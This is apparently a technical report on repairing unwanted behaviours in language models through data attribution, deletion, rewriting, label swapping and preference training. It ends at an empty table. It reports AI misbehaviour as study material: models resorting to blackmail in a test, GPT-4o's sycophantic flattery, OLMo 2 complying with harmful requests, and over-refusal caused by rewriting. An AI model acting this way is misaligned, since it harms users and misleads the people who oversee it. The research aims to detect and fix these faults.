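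| Method | Share of the bad advice deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The activation method looks for training examples on which SFT changed the model's internal activations in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour. It deleted slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did but left only half as much misalignment. The probe is a simple classifier on the model's activations, which Rosser and Lee trained on artificial responses that showed either the behaviour in a strong form or its opposite.

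EK-FAC did little better than random deletion here, but in the bad-advice study it slightly outperformed a nearly perfect classifier. The studies used different data and deleted different amounts, and Paulo and colleagues built a contrast between good and bad answers into their query. Any of these differences could explain the different results. Neither a high detection score nor a sophisticated method guarantees a good repair.

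The LLM judge's deletions left 163 pieces of bad financial advice among nearly 6,000 good examples, and the misalignment still disappeared. In the career-advice experiment, about 295 bad examples were enough to produce the fault, but those models were fine-tuned on nothing else. Although the two experiments aren't directly comparable, they suggest that a few remaining bad examples do much less harm when the rest of the data show good behaviour.

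### Behaviours that survive deletion

Rosser and Lee built the finance mixture only to check that their methods worked. Their main question was whether deletion could remove behaviours that arise in ordinary SFT, where nobody has planted a cause. They started with OLMo 3 7B before SFT and trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the developers' SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT:

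- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

A developer might want to change any of these, though most aren't faults in the usual sense, and the method would be the same.

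For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the data with EK-FAC, the activation method, a probe and an LLM judge. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and scored the new model's answers to 100 questions. Refusal was the only behaviour for which targeted deletion clearly worked better than deleting the same number of random examples. With 10% deleted, the other behaviours hardly declined. References to ethical frameworks did fall in one run that used the probe, but that run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant, and the model scored low on everything else too.

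The most surprising result is that deleting 2,500 examples chosen for their connection with telling users that their feelings are valid did not make the model say this less often. Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

A further experiment helps explain this. The researchers trained the starting model on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validating feelings appeared less strongly, and refusal didn't increase at all. When the researchers added the examples that the LLM judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began to refuse. Removing those examples had weakened refusal, so both results link the behaviour to them.

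Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that survived. SFT may teach them through weak signals spread across nearly all the data, so no small set of examples is responsible. Or the model may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona, so almost any SFT data showing an assistant at work will bring them all out. They lean towards the second. Before SFT, OLMo 3 goes through a "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens that already includes instructions and worked reasoning. When they made the pre-SFT model begin its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening for such reasoning, or counted only its usable answers, most behaviours moved closer to their post-SFT levels, and some reached them. Refusal was again the exception, since the "Okay" did not increase it at all.

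Mid-training can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers tried deletion on a model that had skipped mid-training, it worked somewhat better for the two behaviours they tested, especially validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected. Validating feelings was still hard to remove by deletion even though, like refusal, it seemed to be something SFT had really taught.

They also tried removing the double asterisks that mark bold text from the training data, instead of deleting examples. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. A commenter on the post disputed this result after a quick replication done with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the replication, removing the asterisks did reduce bold text when it covered the right data and not just the coding examples. The post describes removing them from all the training data, so it is unclear whether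 the two tests differed in the way the commenter assumed. The replication also found bold text in 69% of the starting model's answers, compared with 29% in the original, perhaps because the questions were different. The commenter warned that the replication could contain subtle errors.

Another commenter called the post's title mildly misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the work has no bearing on pretraining. Filtering may well be more useful there. Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI from the pretraining data made a model choose misaligned options less often. The quality of the retrained models is another limitation. The small SFT run gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. Models that were worse assistants also tended to show less of each behaviour, which makes it harder to tell a successful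 repair from a poor training run.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

If deletion fails because the remaining data still support a behaviour, replacing the responses to the same prompts might succeed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares two sets of responses to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. A Gemini 3 Flash base model trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Training on OLMo's original responses, which came from other companies' models, did not produce these traits.

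The team then changed the data for only the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Using OLMo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest eliminated the confusion about dates, while dropping the prompts changed almost nothing. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The team thinks related behaviour in the remaining Gemini responses compensates for the deleted ones. They don't know whether this happens because the remaining responses contain milder versions of the trait or because the model infers a whole persona from them.

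They also argue that attribution is a poor fit for this kind of fault. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, which is informative if the behaviour depends on a few examples. If any large enough part of the dataset would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples has no effect, and an accurate method should give every example a low score.

The researchers in that study chose prompts by subject, not by influence score. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests whether influence scores are a good way to choose what to rewrite. The main behaviour was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers trained four models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 SFT examples and ranked the examples with EK-FAC. They selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) predicted to encourage abstention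 most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or replaced each response with one of 80 stock sentences declining to answer.

Deletion and upweighting had weak and erratic effects. They often did no better than the same change to random examples, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't help, and neither did changing twice as many examples. Rewriting worked consistently, and its effect grew with the number of examples. The share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained was:

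| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Comparing against the random column separates the benefit of the new responses from the benefit of choosing which examples to rewrite. Most of the improvement depended on that choice. The influence scores tended to select prompts that really were unanswerable, where declining to answer makes sense. Choosing prompts by the model's internal signal for unanswerability worked less well, probably because many of those examples already had responses that declined to answer, so rewriting them added little. But the models also became less selective about when to abstain. When OLMo2-7B abstained, it was right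 to do so 77% of the time with unchanged data and 68% after the most effective rewriting.

The side effects were more serious in a second test, in which the researchers tried to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests more often. WildJailbreak tests whether a model refuses harmful requests disguised to get past its training. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a low score means the model refuses too many of them. Higher scores are better on both.

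| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | Discourage refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Upweighting | Encourage refusal | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Upweighting | Random | 0.793 | 0.524 |
| Rewriting | Encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewriting | Discourage refusal | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewriting | Random | 0.795 | 0.504 |

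Random deletion alone moved the XSTest score by 0.084, so small differences in this table mean little. Rewriting had much larger effects. The version that improved refusal most, from 0.792 to 0.880, also halved the XSTest score. The researchers attribute the drop to their broad query set, which mixed many kinds of harmful request. The stock responses may also have contributed, because any harmless prompt among the 1,600 would have received a refusal, which directly teaches the model to over-refuse.

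Two other results make the XSTest figures harder to interpret. Rewriting responses to agree to every request should have reduced over-refusal, but when the researchers did this to the examples that encourage refusal, the XSTest score fell to the same 0.252. The new stock responses only promised to help and gave no answer, which may have distorted the score. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where a higher score is also supposed to be better, rewriting towards refusal raised the score from 0.644 to 0.764. This rewriting probably does increase over-refusal, but by an uncertain amount.

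Rewriting, like the label swapping that Xiao and Aranguri used on OLMo 2, falls between attribution and preference training. Attribution chose which examples to change, but the new responses came from outside the training data and reflected a new judgement about how the model should behave. The success of rewriting shows that attribution can be good at deciding where new supervision should go, but not that the old data alone contain what a repair needs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* also did not test whether putting the same effort into new preference pairs would have worked better.

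### Influential examples differ between models

A developer might rank a dataset once, perhaps with a small model to save computing power, and reuse the ranking for every later model. Whether this works seems to depend on what the ranking is for.

Paulo and colleagues computed scores with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and found that scores were less useful for choosing which examples to delete when they came from a different model. Rankings from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When the researchers retrained OLMo after deleting examples, deletions based on its own scores generally changed its behaviour more than deletions based on other models' scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1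 8B also responded best to deletions based on their own scores. The best substitute for a model's own scores sometimes came from a different family.

Rankings taken from another model worked better for rewriting than for deletion. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the two OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of the examples at one end of their rankings and 49.5% at the other, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The researchers also used the one-billion-parameter OLMo's ranking to choose examples for the other three models. Rewriting these examples generally worked much better than rewriting random ones, and in some cases better than using the larger model's own ranking. This is possibly because rewriting mainly needs relevant prompts, and a question with no answer is relevant to any model. Deletion depends on how much the existing response affected a particular model, which may vary more.

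### When deletion works

Deletion is most likely to work when the fault comes from a distinct part of the data and the rest doesn't also produce it. Refusal in OLMo 3 met this condition, because training on code did not produce it. The misalignment from financial advice also met it, even though bad examples made up half of that dataset, so the harmful part doesn't have to be small. It matters more that the method can distinguish the harmful part from the rest and that training on the rest produces better behaviour.

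Deleting data also works only if the model has good behaviour to return to, as OLMo 2 did. The career-advice data contained only bad advice, so after a fifth of it was removed, the model was still learning only from bad advice.

Deletion can fall short if it leaves too many bad examples in place. In the finance test, some misalignment remained when the probe left 1,417 bad examples, but none remained when the LLM judge left 163. Larger deletions also remove more useful data, and they can appear to work just because the model has trained on less. Random deletion in the finance test lowered misalignment from 18.7% to 13.9%. To know how much the ranking contributed, a developer needs to compare it with a random deletion of the same size.

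Retraining took more time and money than attribution in Rosser and Lee's experiments, so it makes sense to check whether deletion could work before trying several versions of it. Their coding experiment suggests a test in which the developer trains the starting checkpoint on part of the data that has no apparent connection with the fault. If the fault still appears, deleting the highest-ranked examples will probably achieve little, and the developer will need to supply better responses.

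## Collecting new preferences and training on them

Preference training is one way to supply better responses. RLHF and DPO use people's comparisons differently, but collecting them takes much the same work for both.

### Prompts and responses

A targeted repair of OLMo 2 starts with harmful requests that include formatting instructions. The team also needs harmless requests with the same instructions. Otherwise the preferred response would always be a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse whenever someone asks for 50 words or fewer. The team must keep some prompts of both kinds out of training to test the repair.

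The next step is to sample responses from the current model, which is hard when the fault is rare. OLMo 2 complied about 7% of the time. If that rate held for every prompt, 86% of pairs of responses to the same prompt would be two refusals, and only 13% would contain one refusal and one harmful answer. Sampling 16 responses per prompt would give a 69% chance of at least one harmful answer, which the team could pair with a refusal.

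A team may be able to make preference pairs for OLMo 2 automatically by adapting a method that Lambert describes for instruction-following. In that method, a developer prompts a model once with a constraint, such as starting each sentence with the letter g, and once without it, and treats the response written under the constraint as the preferred one. OLMo 2 nearly always refuses plain harmful requests, so the team could treat those refusals as the preferred responses and pair them with harmful answers to the versions with formatting instructions. Lambert doesn't discuss this use, and someone would still have to check a sample of the pairs.

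### Comparing the responses

Labellers then read each prompt and mark the better response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from one prompt overlap heavily, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

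Whether a repair works can depend on the instructions given to labellers. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. It did not ask them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness until the final evaluation. Comparisons collected under the training instructions could make OLMo 2's fault worse, because a labeller might prefer the answer that complied with a harmful request.

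Giving the same pairs to several people shows how often they agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures cover every kind of request, and people would probably agree more often about whether a response refuses something harmful. Low agreement can come from carelessness, unclear instructions or real differences of opinion. Better instructions won't remove those differences, so the team has to decide whose preferences to train on.

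Agreement between labellers also limits a reward model's accuracy. When two labellers disagree about a pair, the model can match only one of them, so with 72.6% agreement its average accuracy can't exceed about 86%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular people, though OpenAI had selected all the labellers in the same way.

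### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

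L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

RLHF then trains the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the checkpoint this stage started from. KL divergence measures how different the two models' distributions of responses are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange responses that score well only because no labeller compared anything like them. In a repair, a large β protects the model's other behaviour but may leave more of the fault in place.

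The penalty doesn't prevent every side effect. InstructGPT got worse at several public language benchmarks during RLHF, and OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the training.

### DPO and a worked pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the best possible solution to the RLHF objective, which has a known form:

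π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and would take far too much computing to calculate. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

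L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Suppose the preferred response is a refusal, the rejected one is a harmful answer, and β is 0.1. Partway through training, the refusal is about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model (a log-ratio of +2), and the harmful answer is about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

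The pair also affects the model less than it did at the start. DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability that the current model gives to the ordering opposite to the label, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 for this pair. If a labeller had marked this pair the wrong way round, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62. DPO therefore gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently orders differently from the label, and some of those will be labelling mistakes.

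A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model now gives the good response. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also produce a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the refusal has become less likely. Both responses have lost probability to other responses that nobody compared. The team can only find out what those are by sampling from the new model.

### Testing the new model

The team tests the model on the prompts it set aside and checks for over-refusal and lost skills. The test also needs judges who did not label the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who supplied its training labels. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those people, but their judgements might not capture what the developers wanted. The model may even have learned to exploit quirks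 in how they label.

If the fault remains, the team can sample responses from the new model, collect more comparisons and train again. Ouyang and colleagues say this cycle can be repeated, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with RLHF.

### People or AI feedback

AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a language model costs less than one cent. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled comments for about 8 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. A human preference label probably costs more than 8 cents, because comparing two long answers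 takes more work than classifying a comment.

For OLMo 2, collecting 1,000 pairs that each contain one refusal and one harmful answer would take about 7,700 comparisons if the team sampled two responses at random each time. Labelling them would cost at least $7,700 if people did it, at Lambert's lower figure, and less than $77 if a model did. If a cheap classifier found the harmful answers first, the human labels would cost about $1,000. At this scale, the cost of labels is unlikely to decide which repair a large developer chooses.

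Whether AI labels are good enough seems to depend on the task. *RLTHF* (2025) compared DPO training on human labels with training on GPT-4o's labels, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each model's answers against those of the SFT model. On a dataset of summaries, the model trained on human labels won 60.2% of the time and the model trained on GPT-4o's labels won 59.2%. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, they won 55.7% and 49.2%, so training on GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement over the SFT model.

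The same study found that a mixture of AI and human labels worked best. The researchers trained a reward model on AI labels for a quarter of the data, had people correct the labels where this seemed most useful, and used the resulting reward model to relabel the whole dataset. With human labels for only 6–7% of the data, this method beat full human labelling on both datasets, possibly because the reward model smoothed out some human mistakes. Models newer than GPT-4o may be better labellers. The judge was also a model, so people might rate the answers differently.

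People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. Asking more people averages out individual carelessness, but asking the same model again tends to repeat its errors. GPT-4o, for example, repeatedly favoured harmful answers when grading OLMo 2's data. People also share biases, such as a preference for length and flattery. Lambert mentions another, prefix bias, where the opening of a response affects the choice too much. He reports that academic studies find AI preference data about as good as human data, yet leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

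### How many comparisons, and which ones

InstructGPT's reward model used rankings for 33,000 prompts. Recent work suggests that a team needs far fewer comparisons if it chooses them well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of collecting feedback for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The simplest, offline RLHF, sampled every response from the starting model. An online version sampled from the current model and updated it after every 64 comparisons.

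Their best method was also online, but it generated 16 responses to each prompt and collected a preference between the two whose ordering was most uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model and measured how much their predictions differed. In one example, the model had to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral". Two refusals from OLMo 2 would be as uninformative as the first pair.

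This method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF that used 200,000. The researchers extrapolate to a 1,000-fold reduction at a million comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated all the labellers' choices and also scored the final models. It made its choices by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the trained reward models also assumed. Real labellers may not fit that formula as well.

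Other studies have also found that choosing pairs carefully helps. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that a method modelled on Swiss-system tournaments beat random pairing when the budget for labels was small. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality to decide which pair to label next, and reports strong results with fewer annotations. These studies all concern general preference learning, so a developer can't use them to work out how many pairs would remove one particular fault.

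Fresh responses are also useful in a repair because they contain the mistakes the model still makes, whereas an old dataset increasingly contains mistakes it no longer makes as it improves. But updating after every 64 comparisons requires labels to arrive almost continuously, and human data usually come in weekly batches. Asghari and colleagues also tested a compromise in which they drew new responses after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained from the start. It did better than offline RLHF, though each round repeats the training.

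### What deletion can't teach

New preference data can teach a model a response that the old data lack. For example, when someone asks for something harmful to yell at their parents, OLMo 2's developers might want the model to decline and then offer to help with the argument.

In RLHF, the reward model can only score what the language model generates, so the language model must already give the desired response occasionally. By the formula for the best solution, if one response scores a point higher than all the others and β is 0.1, its odds increase by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response that the model gave once in a thousand times would rise to 96%, but one that it gave once in a million times would reach only about 2%, and in practice training would almost never sample it. A person or a stronger model can write examples of such a rare response, and the team can train on them with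 SFT first or use them as the preferred responses in DPO pairs.

New labels can also express a preference that has changed. Suppose 900 old pairs prefer a refusal to a careful answer to a medical question, and the developers now want the answer. Deleting those pairs removes the old preference but doesn't express the new one. Adding new pairs expresses it, but may not be enough. If the team adds 100 new pairs to the 900 old ones, the reward model that best fits the mixture gives the refusal a 90% chance of being preferred, which means scoring it about 2.2 points above the answer. Zhang and colleagues were therefore right to question whether new data override the old. Training on the new pairs alone avoids the conflict, although the KL penalty still keeps the model close to what it learned before.

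### What broad preference data did

A team may be tempted to skip the targeted set and train on a large public dataset of general preferences. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested what this does to five aspects of a model's behaviour. They took three Pythia models and one Llama model, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied either DPO or RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average changes, over all the models and both algorithms, were:

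| Measure | Overall change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% worse | SFT |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse | SFT |
| Leaking private information | 12% worse | PPO and DPO |

The rate at which models failed to recognise immoral actions fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Every action in this test was immoral, so "yes, this is immoral" was always the correct answer. In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that became more inclined to say yes would therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second. The researchers suggest that the preference data made models more agreeable, and they offer this as an explanation for the stereotyping. It could also explain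 some of the improvement in recognising immoral actions.

The toxicity result shows that imitation and comparison can have opposite effects. A toxicity classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. SFT taught the models to copy preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while the comparisons taught them to favour the less toxic response in most pairs. Two of the three measures that worsened did so mainly during SFT, so a repair that uses only comparisons might avoid some of this damage.

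Human feedback doesn't always make models less truthful. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the same benchmark, although OpenAI graded written answers and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used multiple choice. InstructGPT's smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so the small size of the models in the later study may partly explain why they became less truthful. The effect also depends on what labellers reward, and the HH dataset was not built to improve these five measures.

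The researchers then used attribution to look for the training data behind the changes. They calculated influence scores for each stage with DataInf, using the imitation loss for SFT, the reward-model loss for PPO and the DPO loss for DPO. Their queries paired the model's answers from before and after the stage. They averaged the scores into one figure for each stage and measure, where a higher figure means that more of the data contributed to the change.

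Some of these averages fit the test results. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average for privacy was 0.040 for SFT, 0.088 for PPO and 0.124 for DPO, and most of the leakage arose during PPO and DPO. For truthfulness, however, the average was slightly higher for DPO than for SFT, although SFT caused most of the decline. The researchers explain low averages by saying that a few examples may be causing the change, which makes it hard for any result to count against the method.

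The researchers also picked out pairs that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their expectations. In one, the prompt asked how to steal an identity and the preferred response recommended malware. Checking hand-picked pairs gives weaker evidence than finding such pairs at the top of a ranking, which DataInf had done poorly in the 2024 test by Li, Zhao and colleagues. The researchers suggest removing the worst examples but did not retrain without them. The study therefore locates the side effects in particular stages but does not show that attribution could repair them.

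### When feedback causes the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

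OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, so adding one reduces the relative influence of the others. Suppose the main signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and user ratings favour the flattering one by 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Similarly, OpenAI believes that the changes in its GPT‑4o update together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and says that newer data and changes to memory may also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

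The tests before release did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those users were poor judges of sycophancy because the new reward signal had trained the model to win something close to their approval.

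OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and the next day it began restoring the previous version. These first steps did not involve deleting data or collecting new preferences. Restoring an old version is quick when a good one exists, but it discards whatever the update improved. To keep those improvements, OpenAI would have had to train again with different signals and test for sycophancy using a measure other than users' approval.

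## Repairing an existing preference dataset

When a fault comes from preference data, a developer may be able to repair it without collecting new labels. Each preference pair contains two responses to the same prompt. If the label is wrong, the better response is already in the dataset, marked as rejected, and the developer can correct the pair by reversing the label. An SFT example has only one response, so correcting it means finding another.

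### What deletion and label swapping change

Suppose 100 pairs each contain a refusal and a harmful answer to the same kind of harmful request. The labels favour the harmful answer in 60 pairs and the refusal in 40. A reward model that fits these labels predicts that people will prefer the harmful answer 60% of the time. If the developer deletes 30 of the 60 pairs that favour the harmful answer, 30 of the remaining 70 still favour it, and the prediction falls to 43%. Swapping the labels on those 30 pairs instead lowers it to 30%.

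Swapping the labels has a larger effect than deleting the pairs because it adds 30 correct labels as well as removing 30 wrong ones. It is also riskier, since swapping a correctly labelled pair trains the model to prefer the worse response, while deleting it only loses one useful example. Neither change helps much when both responses in a pair are harmful.

### Finding the pairs behind OLMo 2's fault

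OLMo 2 tends to comply with harmful requests when they include a formatting instruction. This behaviour is a good test of this kind of repair because it came from bad labels among the model's 378,341 preference pairs. To build their query set, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 responses to each one from the SFT checkpoint and 100 from the DPO checkpoint, then did the same with a formatting instruction added. GPT-5-mini graded the responses for harm. They kept only the 150 prompts that produced harmful responses from the DPO checkpoint with the formatting instruction, but not from the DPO checkpoint without it or from the SFT checkpoint in either case.

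Next, they ran a harmful and a harmless response to each prompt through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations at layer 20 over the words of each response. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector for that prompt. The mean of the 150 vectors is the probing vector, v. Each preference pair has a vector of its own, d, which is the preferred response's average activation minus the rejected one's. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

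score = v · d / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means a close match. The cosine does not depend on the length of the vectors, so a pair whose responses barely differ can score as high as one whose responses differ greatly.

Before using the vector to rank data, Xiao and Aranguri checked that it captured the fault. They added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the model answered harmful requests. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% when the prompt included a formatting instruction but hardly changed otherwise, so the vector represents something more specific than harmfulness.

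In most of the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The requests often included detailed instructions on tone and format. Some of the labels are debatable. In one of the top five pairs that Xiao and Aranguri describe, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In a pair near the bottom of the ranking, the preferred response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Whether either label is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the model, which can't be determined from the ranking.

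### Results after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probing vector with three other ways of choosing pairs. The first was LESS, the gradient method described earlier, adapted to the DPO loss. The second was an LLM judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. The third was random selection. After each retraining, they sampled 100 responses to each of the 120 test prompts, which came from real users. GPT-5-mini graded these responses too, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

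With unchanged data, 7.63% of responses were harmful. This average hides large differences between prompts, and the model complied 95% of the time with one request about a business competitor. The percentages of harmful responses after each change were:

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
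| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

The probing vector gave the best results with 30,000 pairs. Deleting them cut the fault by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. When fewer pairs were deleted, the LLM judge and LESS did better. Deleting the judge's top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, removed more than half of the fault.

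Every targeted deletion beat every random one, so the rankings clearly found pairs that mattered. It is much less clear which ranking is best. The random deletions gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider range than suggested by the reported 95% intervals, most of which extend less than half a point either way. Those intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs, and the study gives only one result for each condition. With 30,000 pairs deleted, the probing vector and the LLM judge differed by 0.75 points, about half the range of the random results.

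The same problem affects Xiao and Aranguri's explanation for why LESS did worse when they deleted 30,000 pairs than when they deleted 12,000. They suggest that gradient scores become noisy further down the ranking. But LESS got its best result, 2.51%, when they swapped the same 30,000 pairs, which would be surprising if the ranking had become too noisy to be useful.

Swapping 30,000 labels chosen at random also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, about a third below the baseline. Random wrong labels probably weaken everything DPO teaches, including the fault, and so leave the model closer to the SFT checkpoint, which almost never complied. The fairest measure of the probing vector's contribution to swapping is therefore the drop from 4.96% to 1.66%, which is still a two-thirds reduction.

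The results for small swaps are harder to explain. With all three targeted rankings, swapping 3,000 labels reduced the fault less than deleting the same pairs, the opposite of what the example with 100 pairs predicts. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correct labels to overcome the noise in the rest, but that doesn't explain why deletion, which adds no correct labels, did better.

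### Side effects and costs

Xiao and Aranguri tested the retrained models on GSM8K (mathematics problems), IFEval (following instructions) and XSTest. For XSTest, they report the percentage of harmless requests refused, so a lower figure is better.

| Training data | GSM8K | IFEval | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
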